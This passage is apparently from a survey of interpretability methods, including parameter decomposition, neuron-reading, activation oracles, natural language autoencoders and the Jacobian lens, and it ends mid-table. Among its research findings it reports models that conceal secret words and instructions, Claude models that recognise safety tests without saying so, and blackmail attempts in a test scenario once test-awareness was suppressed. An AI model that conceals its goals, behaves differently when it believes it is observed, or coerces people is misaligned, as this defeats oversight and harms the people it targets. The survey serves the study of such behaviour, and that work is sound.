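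Storing many full copies of a network's weights is expensive. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which appeared in June 2025, kept the same goals but changed how the method pursues them. Later versions, including the one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each table of weights as a sum of very simple tables:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term in the sum except the last, Δ, is a subcomponent. It measures how far the input points in the direction v and outputs u multiplied by that amount. For example, if v is (1, 0) and u is (0, 2), the subcomponent measures 3 for the input (3, 5) and outputs (0, 6). Δ contains whatever the subcomponents miss.

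A second network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is for each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). "Removable" is hard to define because subcomponents can cancel each other out. If one adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes them together would make both seem unnecessary, even though removing just one changes the output by 3. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the model to keep working when they remove any combination of the unnecessary subcomponents, wholly or partly.

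This rule also excludes a trivial solution in which every training example has its own set of weights, which gives the right output on that example only. With a correction term, these sets could add up to the original weights, but they would be a lookup table that explained nothing about the network. The rule excludes them because adding parts of one set to another would ruin the second set's output.

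Nobody can try every combination, so training uses random combinations along with ones that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. The full objective is a weighted sum of five terms:

- the change in the model's predictions when the adversary removes subcomponents
- the change when the program removes them at random
- the number of subcomponents needed per token
- a penalty on subcomponents that are needed often, to discourage one from combining unrelated jobs
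- the size of Δ

The adversary makes this test stricter than the mean ablation Gao and colleagues used on their sparse models. It resembles the tougher test a commenter suggested after Drori's experiments.

The team, whose core contributors work at the interpretability company Goodfire, applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention layers and MLPs. The resulting decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, with an average of 205 needed per token. Unlike transcoders, the method also covers attention, and it found subcomponents with recognisable functions spread across several heads. The researchers also changed which emoticons the model predicted by editing one subcomponent.

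The decomposition still loses a lot of the model's ability. The table shows the loss without Δ and the share of the original training needed to reach that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All of them | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unnecessary ones partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those rated above zero | 2.94 | 12% |
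| Only those rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An explanation that uses only the necessary subcomponents therefore describes a model that has had about a tenth as much training. The result for GPT-4 was similar, although here the decomposition covers every layer. The models differ so much in size that the comparison means little.

The adversary exposes a more serious weakness. Given 20 steps to search for a damaging combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents, it changed the model's predictions by 0.83, where 0 means no change. With 160 steps the change was 25, and with 320 it was 40, so some of these combinations matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition has to survive every attack, because an adversary can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network. But they expect that much better robustness is possible.

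### Larger models and looser tests

The post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the approach as "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about, but later results make this look optimistic. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, used the Goodfire method on one table of weights from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. A language model then had to pick the odd one out of five passages, four that activated a given component and one that activated a different component. It succeeded 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues also found that the method's original version didn't reproduce single tables accurately enough to include in their comparison of circuits.

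Cao and colleagues got better results by combining the two kinds of decomposition. In their method, a separate feature in the model's activations switches on each component of the weights. They train the components to reproduce the output of their own table of weights, whereas the Goodfire method uses only the model's final predictions. On the same Gemma table, the language model found the odd passage 62 percent of the time.

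Cao's team evaluated their method on one table of weights per model, in models with up to 8 billion parameters (Qwen-3-8B). Yan's team replaced one table in a 27-billion-parameter model and all the attention and MLP tables in GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. GPT-2 small is therefore the largest model that any of these methods has fully decomposed, and it is tiny by current standards.

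Cao and colleagues' method works at a larger scale, but it omits the requirement that components survive removal in many combinations. They left this out because it had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Their components may be easier to interpret and edit, but without the requirement, researchers have less reason to expect that explanations of separate inputs will fit together.

### Still one prompt at a time

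A method can cover the whole model without explaining all of it. Each attribution graph, for example, describes how the model handles a single prompt, because its error terms and attention patterns come from that prompt. The features stay the same across prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read the connections between them directly, as the Circuits team had done with neurons.

Most of these connections were hard to interpret. With millions of features writing to the same residual stream, almost every pair has some connection. When two features are never active together, their connection can be strong without ever affecting the model. The team tried giving more weight to features that are often active at the same time, which removed many of these irrelevant connections. But this also hides connections where one feature keeps another from activating, since those two features are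 seldom active together.

They had more success when they restricted the analysis to sums of two numbers below 100. There are only 10,000 such sums, so the researchers could check when each feature is active across all of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, one set of features tracks the approximate size of the answer and another tracks its last digit. For 36 + 59, a feature that detects a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. The connections between these features made sense across all the sums. But the researchers had mislabelled some of the features when they looked only at examples of text. For instance, they thought the "6 plus 9" feature represented the answer's last digit.

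Parameter decomposition also begins with individual inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues traced by hand how the subcomponents interact on a few prompts about pronouns and closing brackets. They call these explanations incomplete because their graphs don't yet show how subcomponents combine inside the neurons.

They do have a plan for combining such explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one input, and another set explains its output on a second. If the decomposition is robust enough, a model containing both sets will still give the right output on both inputs. Researchers could then merge explanations of single inputs into an explanation of a narrow behaviour, such as closing brackets, and merge those into broader explanations until they had covered the whole model.

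This strategy is also incremental, but it expands from a few inputs to many instead of from a few neurons to their neighbours. It avoids one difficulty the Circuits team faced, because the components already exist for the entire network. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how robust a decomposition has to be for the merging to work, or whether theirs is robust enough.

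## Reading the neurons of large language models directly

Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and parameter decomposition all assume that a network's own neurons are the wrong units to study. Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped to establish that idea as a co-author of *Zoom In* and first author of the curve detector papers. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls an informal working hypothesis, that the idea was a mistake and that researchers had misread their early evidence. If he is right, researchers can study neurons without first training a second model to untangle them.

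### A second look at InceptionV1

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, and the leading explanation was superposition. Cammarata instead thinks the architecture made the late layers learn badly, and weak interpretability tools made them look worse than they were. Researchers have since found ways to help deep layers learn. When Cammarata applied such improvements to InceptionV1 without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

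This is good evidence against superposition as the cause. If the original network had mixed unrelated things because it had too few neurons, the new version should have had to do the same. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things. The larger ones had separate neurons for specific kinds.

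The essay also reinterprets the circuit that led the *Zoom In* team to propose superposition. In this circuit, the car feature spreads over neurons that mostly detect dogs. The team assumed that later neurons recover the car feature from this mixture, but Cammarata now says that none do, and he knows of no published second example. He has also changed his mind about the famous cat-and-car neuron, which he now thinks responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

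The V shape is weaker evidence than the retrained networks. After seeing which images activate a neuron, it is easy to spot a shape they share, and the V shape would also have to explain the response to cat legs. Cammarata's account of the late layers does not explain some earlier findings. Gorton found curve detectors spread across several neurons much nearer the input, where a fault in the late layers would make no difference.

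### How a neuron picks up several jobs

Cammarata's alternative to superposition is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing also comes to detect something related, and then something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might conclude that it detected two unrelated things.

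If a network combines features because they seldom occur together, as the superposition theory holds, knowing one of a neuron's functions is almost no help in finding the others. It is more useful under recursive generalization, where each function developed from an earlier one, so a researcher can look for the rest among related functions.

But a determined researcher can find a chain of associations between almost any two concepts. Watching neurons during training makes this less of a problem, because if the proposed chain is right, a neuron has to respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself". Cammarata retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture and followed the least readable neurons he could find. He reports that they gradually came to respond to sensibly related concepts, and that he has seen the same pattern everywhere he has looked.

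### Poles and thresholds

Earlier attempts to read the neurons of language models found few that were interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. Another 7 percent or so have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results.

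Poles exist because neurons in most current language models are more complicated than the simple kind described earlier. Each neuron computes two totals from its inputs, *g* and *u*, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*

A neuron's activation is SiLU(*g*) times *u*. SiLU acts as a gate that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. If *g* is 3, the activation is about 11 when *u* is 4 and about −11 when *u* is −4. If *g* is −3, the activation stays close to zero for both values of *u*. A neuron can therefore be strongly active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction is called a pole.

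Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a neuron's two poles respond to nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, so they can detect quite different things. A neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles rather than one mixed neuron. This is reasonable because the two poles push later layers in opposite directions, but it raises the score. If 90 percent of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons have one main job at each pole.

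The score also depends on how strong an activation must be for the researcher to count it. Qwen's Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with Trump, and its Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A researcher who counts these responses will find more neurons with several functions, though the functions are usually related. The researcher also has to decide whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely and considered only strong activations, about 97 percent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included an overall number because early reviewers wanted one, and he warns against relying on it too heavily.

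There is no agreed unit for how strongly a neuron responds to a concept. Wilam (2026) points out in *Calibrated concept profiles* that a difference of 0.5 is large for a neuron whose activation usually varies by tenths, but trivial for one that varies by tens. Wilam proposes measuring each neuron against its own usual spread, on prompts drawn twice from a stated distribution, so that others can repeat the measurement. In a small coding model, cruder baselines picked out different neurons for the same concept.

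Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the effect of the threshold in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, by testing how easy it is to tell passages that activate one unit from passages that activate another. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the full range of activations. So both sides are partly right about what neurons look like. It is still an open question whether the weak activations matter for what the model does.

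### Testing the labels

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, measured the effect of removing weak neuron activations from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides the neurons in each layer into groups, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts to process each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the experts raised the model's loss by 2.9 percent.

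In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 2.9 percent would undo between a fifth and three-quarters of the training. The share could be very different for Qwen, but "weak" activations may still carry much of what a model learns late in training.

Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, to find out what the strong activations do. They grouped similar cases into modes. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron mainly related to Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

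AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron's behaviour, and the team tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A judge model used a description to predict whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95 percent of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A model used the description to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting these predictions repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
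- A model used the description to write new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy to pass. If a neuron responded only to Denver's sports teams, the vague description "Colorado" would still distinguish the passages that activate it from random ones. A harder version would use near misses, such as passages about skiing in Colorado. Passing the third test is more impressive, because it is hard to write text that activates a neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of real text if you are wrong about what the neuron responds to.

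The second test resembles Christiano's proposal to replace a piece of the network, but Christiano's substitute would have to calculate its output efficiently from the earlier neurons. In this test, a language model guesses the activation from the text and a description of the neuron. This can confirm what a neuron responds to even if no one knows how the network produces that response.

Good results on ordinary text may also miss the cases that matter for safety. The forum user testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers wanted interpretability to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Whether neurons are readable enough for that depends on which prompts researchers test.

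### More neurons in larger models

The removal experiment covered one model, so an independent team repeated it on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (inneratom-ai, 2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*). The team allowed the loss to rise by the same 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons each model needed per token.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the larger models have so many more neurons that the number they needed still rose in every family without experts:

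| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These shares are much higher than Goodfire's 7.8 percent, partly because that figure excludes the neurons of one expert in Goodfire's model. This expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. With those neurons included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers this to 12 percent.

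The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sent only punctuation to one expert, every neuron in that expert would appear to specialise in punctuation. In two mixture-of-experts models, the team replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering program and found that the neurons looked almost as selective. The team hasn't yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it receives.

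These results don't contradict the estimate of 90 percent, despite the post's title. A model could need 286,000 neurons per token and still have a clear label for each one. The team plans to test the labels separately. The results show how long a complete account of even one token might be, though an account of one behaviour could leave out most of those neurons.

### Support from outside Goodfire

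Other researchers had begun to reconsider neurons as a useful unit of analysis before the essay appeared. Arora and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, had found that circuits made of neurons can be as small and faithful as circuits made of learned features, at least in some settings.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many learned features are close copies of neurons, meaning that their input and output directions both nearly match those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3's 1-billion-parameter model, these features made up 5.9 percent of the dictionary but 57.9 percent of all feature activations. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the shares were 37.1 and 82.8 percent. If most of the features active in a late layer are close copies of neurons, researchers could have read the neurons directly.

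The same study found disadvantages to using neurons instead of learned features. Matches between the two are rare in the first half of the network, and learned features are much better at capturing specific two-word phrases. For 75.6 percent of the phrases tested, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while the best-matching neuron almost never was. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons, the model's predictions were poor until they trained a correction to the output. With that correction, the neurons preserved the predictions better than transcoders did, though they reproduced the layer's output less accurately.

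A neuron can also seem less coherent than it is if researchers consider only what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds to a question about password-cracking software and to one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to output "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

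They also found that facts are spread over many neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many of them, although these neurons generally represent related concepts. So a researcher could read every neuron behind a fact and still have to work out how they combine to produce it.

### Ninety percent and 0.01 percent

Enthusiasts called the essay a major moment in the history of science, but some prominent researchers were unimpressed. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. ARC's Jacob Hilton wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

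Hilton's and Cammarata's numbers differ by nearly four orders of magnitude, but they can both be right because they measure different things. Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles that have a recognisable function, while Hilton's is how much of the model's computation anyone understands. ARC's standard for understanding a network is to deduce its behaviour from its weights.

A rough calculation suggests that Hilton's figure of 0.01 percent is, if anything, too high. In a model with a trillion parameters, 0.01 percent is 100 million parameters, or 2,000 circuits the size of the curve circuit in InceptionV1. Nobody has explained close to 2,000 such circuits in a single model, and the explanation of the curve circuit itself falls short of ARC's standard. Hilton may have arrived at the figure differently.

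In Olah's comparison of a neural network to a compiled program, a neuron's label is like a variable name. A researcher who knows the name still doesn't know which instructions set the variable or what the program does with it. Even descriptions far more precise than any English label can leave a lot unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had formulas for 85 percent of the neurons in the modular-addition network, but researchers continued to disagree for years about how the network combines its two inputs.

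There are also far more connections than neurons. The figures from inneratom-ai imply that the largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. Each needs one description, or two if each pole gets its own. But there are more than 800 billion pairs of neurons, and any two in different layers could be connected through the residual stream. Most of these connections are probably unimportant, but somebody has to find and explain the ones that matter. Labels for MLP neurons also don't cover attention heads, which determine what information each neuron receives from the rest of the text.

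Small groups of neurons that work together may be a more useful unit than single neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes an automatic search for such groups in Llama-3.1-8B. The search found thousands of groups, including some for grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic, without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance. On 10.3 percent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons was both necessary and sufficient within at least one layer. This is progress towards explaining computation, because the groups had to pass causal tests. But almost 90 percent of prompts had no such group, and a group that passes in one layer still depends on unexplained parts of other layers.

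Reliable labels would still help the incremental strategy a great deal. Polysemantic neurons stalled the work on InceptionV1, and Olah's induction test can't begin without a theory of every neuron in a layer. If Cammarata is right, agents could draft most of those theories, and researchers could start from almost any part of a model instead of working forward from the input. The researchers would then have to check the drafts, and Hilton says that kind of checking has barely begun.

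Labels can also be useful without a full explanation. This matters to researchers such as Neel Nanda. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical safety problems directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

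## Describing a whole model from the top down

Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had a correct label, someone would still have to combine more than a million labels to say what the model was doing. Top-down methods skip that step by describing what the whole model represents at some point in its calculation, without first explaining the parts that produced it.

### Directions from contrasting prompts

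Zou, Phan and colleagues, including Dan Hendrycks, named and promoted a top-down approach in *Representation Engineering* (2023), drawing on cognitive neuroscience. Hendrycks later argued that interpretability should start from high-level properties. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the approach into reading a concept from a model's activations and controlling the model by changing those activations.

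To read a concept such as honesty, a researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in that concept, for instance by telling it to answer truthfully or to lie. The simplest version then subtracts one average activation from the other:

v = average activation on honest prompts − average activation on dishonest prompts

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction v is (2, 0), because only the first number differs. The researcher can then measure how far any new activation points along v. To control the model, the researcher adds a multiple of v to its activations while it runs, which is called steering. Zou and colleagues applied these methods to honesty, harmlessness, power-seeking and other problems.

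The method takes little compute and works on a model whose circuits nobody has explained. But v contains everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, so if the dishonest prompts are also ruder, v partly measures rudeness. Steering with v changes the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the model normally uses v in the same way. The researcher also has to choose the concept in advance, but Olah wanted interpretability partly to find problems that nobody had thought to look for.

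Other top-down research describes a network's structure. Daniel Filan and colleagues study clusterability, or how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability*, Jenner lists their work among the few clear examples of research on high-level structure. When neurons make sense only as a group, a good division would show which neurons belong together, but researchers would still have to find out what each group does.

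Jenner thinks a study of AlphaZero, a chess program, combines elements of top-down and small-part research. The researchers found that the program represents many concepts human players use, which suggests how it judges a position. They could only guess how it uses those concepts to choose a move.

### Asking a model about activations

Language models can also describe activations in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, retrained copies of several models to answer questions about the originals' activations. The researcher runs the original model on a prompt, saves some activations, and inserts them into the oracle's prompt next to a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The insertion follows this formula:

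h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here v is the saved activation, h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder in its prompt, and ‖ ‖ means length. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from different layers enter at a similar strength.

The oracles learned from about a million examples. Some were questions about a conversation's hidden instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words before or after the place the activations came from.

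The tests were very different from this training. One used models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed coded instructions that it had learned not to reveal, and the oracle scored 59 percent, compared with 52 percent for the earlier methods. The oracle had never been trained on activations from a model with extra training. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, it did worse than a method that ignores activations and has the model complete a user message that begins "The secret is".

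In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix three problems with these oracles. The oracles often give false answers, and some of their answers are too vague to be wrong. An oracle can also reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, so its answer may be correct but reveal no more about the model than the text does.

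To discourage this, the team wrote new training questions about how a model's reasoning would continue, choosing ones hard to answer from the text so far. They also inserted activations from more layers into the oracle, and at greater strength. The oracle's overall benchmark score, on which guessing gets 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

The improved oracles still often give false answers, but asking the same question several times helps. On the secret-word task, the original oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time when it used a single activation. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers that at least eight out of ten attempts agreed on, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but fewer than a fifth of cases passed this filter.

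### From activations to text and back

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for most of what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for them. Their method uses two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for a small error between the original h and the copy ĥ:

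score = 1 − average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²

The second average is the error from always guessing the mean activation, h̄. If that error is 10 and the reconstruction's error is 3, the score is 0.7. The two copies first train on summaries that Claude wrote, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This score doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the pair could have developed a private code. The team checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

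Researchers don't need to start with a specific question to use this method, so it can reveal things they didn't suspect. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where it answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but untranslated responses, and they later found such examples.

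The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety tests without saying so. They took descriptions from 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its own text. In ordinary coding sessions they flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from a "this is a test" direction, computed from contrasting prompts, raised or lowered the share of flagged transcripts as expected.

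These results are useful for comparing evaluations, but the rates themselves mean little. In a scenario that tests whether the model will resort to blackmail, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did, probably because 50 points are a small sample of a long response.

The main problem is that the descriptions contain invented details. One description, for a passage about Korean historical records, cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more often true. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for judging individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the reconstructions improved, so a better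 reconstruction score doesn't mean a more truthful description.

Researchers can check a verbaliser's claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't do the same for its claims about what the model is planning or suspects, which interest them most. The verbaliser is itself a large language model, so it might have inferred something plausible that the original model never represented, and nobody can trace a phrase in its output to a particular part of the activation. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which a model might be unable to describe even though other methods can detect it.

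### The Jacobian lens

A simpler kind of tool lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to output. Researchers have long used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at a middle layer directly into token scores, as if the model had no further layers. The logit lens works near the output but poorly in earlier layers, because later layers change how the model represents information.

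*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026 with a plain-language summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it in two steps:

J = average of ∂h(final layer) ÷ ∂h(middle layer)
scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

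J is a table that records how a small change in each number at the middle layer affects each number at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The second formula applies J to an activation h, rescales the result, and uses the model's own output weights W to score every token. Softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the researchers see a ranked list of tokens.

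The team averaged over 1,000 prompts because the result from a single prompt mixes what an activation generally means with how the model is using it in that prompt. Suppose pushing the activation slightly in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in a text about webs, 0.3 in one about animals and 0.1 in one about cooking. The average, 0.3, reflects a general link between that direction and the word.

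On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent in Haiku 4.5.

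Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, "8", as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then retrieves its number of legs. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that the "spider" swap worked because the "spider" direction already partly encoded the answer.

The team also computed directions for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over related prompts, much as in representation engineering. They split each direction into the part the lens can express and the rest. The first part made up only about 10 to 15 percent of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended 61 percent of the time. Swapping the rest worked 28 percent of the time, and only 6 percent when the team stopped that swap from affecting the first part. So most of a direction computed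 from prompts may have little to do with the answer.

### A workspace and what happens outside it

The researchers argue that the representations the lens can read work like the global workspace that some neuroscientists believe exists in the brain. In that theory, a small selection of the brain's activity becomes available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

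If models have such a workspace, many different calculations should be able to use the same representation. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question, swaps succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers, perhaps because the lens captures small numbers badly.

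Removing the strongest lens directions at every position provided better evidence. The model's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but it could still judge a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

The same experiments show that the lens can miss information the model uses. To continue a passage with a fixed line width, a model has to track the length of each line. The model in the experiment broke lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65. An auditor who relied on the lens during the first task might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't tracking line length. For the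 same reason, an auditor might miss a harmful behaviour that had become routine.

The lens can also identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it doesn't show how those concepts are related. A reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" in a list can't tell what the model is doing with them.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the paper. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* distinguishes methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms, and puts the lens firmly in the first group. Nanda found the multi-step reasoning experiments convincing. He thinks the lens is useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour, but less useful for confirming them.

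In the blackmail scenario, for example, the lens displayed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. They concluded that the model had held back partly because it recognised the test. Nanda thinks this is probably at least partly right, but points out that the intervention may also have stopped the model from writing those words, which would affect everything it wrote afterwards.

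Nanda's team reproduced many of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 prompts to compute the lens. *J-Lens* reports a failed attempt on the much smaller GPT-2, where the logit lens ranked the correct answer higher than this lens did in all 11 layers tested. The Anthropic team had studied only large models and left open whether small ones have a similar workspace.

The original lens showed mostly noise in the first third of a model, which could mean that the workspace starts later or that the lens doesn't work there. A later version, *R-lens*, reduces the errors that build up as the calculation of J passes back through the layers. On the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the original lens didn't show it until layer 20. Removing R-lens's directions also usually hurt the model's answers more than removing the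 original lens's directions. At least some of the noise therefore came from the original lens, although R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) built this change into a version called the J++ lens. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate J for each cluster, and combines these using learned weights, which mostly discard the noisy clusters. The result is still one table per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, but describe the work as preliminary.

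### Three accounts of a rhyme

Rhyming is a good case for comparing these methods with circuit explanations, because researchers have used both to study how a model plans the end of a line. Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found that the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it began the second line.

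Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same plan in Opus 4.6 by reading a description of one activation. They then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and converted both versions back into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activation, the model stopped using "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

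Using the Jacobian lens, researchers detected "fight" inside the model at the start of a line that the model then ended with "the coming fight". When they swapped "fight" for "light", the model wrote "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the plan affects how the model builds up to the rhyme.

All three methods identify a planned word. The attribution graph is the most precise, because it also shows which earlier features contributed to the plan and by how much. The other two show little about how the model arrived at the plan. But each graph covers one prompt and may take hours to interpret, while an agent can search the descriptions or word lists from many transcripts.

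The table compares what each method requires and what happens when it goes wrong. A GPU-hour is one high-end AI chip running for one hour. The models differ in size, so the GPU-hour figures are only a rough guide.

| Method | Result | Preparation | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrasting prompts | A score for one chosen concept | Two sets of prompts | The score measures something else that differed |
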